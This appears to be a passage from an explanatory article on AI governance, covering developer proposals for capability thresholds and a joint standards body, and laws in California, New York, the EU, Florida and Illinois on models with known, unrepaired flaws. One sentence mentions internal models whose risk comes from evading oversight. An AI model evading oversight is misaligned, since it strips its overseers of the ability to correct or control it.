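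By December, the developers were proposing common rules. OpenAI's leaders wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and they wanted companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a threshold. InfoCom notes that they didn't say how anyone would enforce these rules. There is also no agreed way to measure the thresholds. OpenAI favours a score for how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the score is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect some improvements in reasoning.

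Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. If it works, the objection to stopping alone will be much weaker. Until then, a developer that cites the planned body as a reason to keep running a dangerous system is relying on a promised fix for the competition problem.

### What the law requires

Most of the new laws on frontier AI require developers to assess serious risks and disclose how they manage them. The laws don't set a limit on expected deaths or a deadline for repairs, both of which American aviation officials set for a faulty aircraft.

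California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The act doesn't prohibit developers from continuing to use a model with a known, unrepaired flaw. But the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a promise to stop is more binding if it is in the framework.

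Anthropic and OpenAI have separate documents for their legal duties, so a voluntary pledge such as the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't necessarily bind them in law. OpenAI introduced its document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in a post (OpenAI, 2026). It covers released models, but covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from evading oversight. The Hugging Face incident shows why covering internal models matters.

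New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also leaves developers to decide whether an unrepaired risk is acceptable.

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks as well as assess them. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise to take steps such as restricting or withdrawing it. They make that judgement themselves at first, but the European Commission can demand further safeguards or restrict the model. A company's plan could include a promised fix, but the promise wouldn't make a risk acceptable before the fix was in place.

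Florida's attorney general has tried to get a similar result through the courts. In September 2026, he asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. A supplier's promise of a fairer version would be little help to an employer with biased software, because the law applies to the software's effect on people it has already been used to judge.
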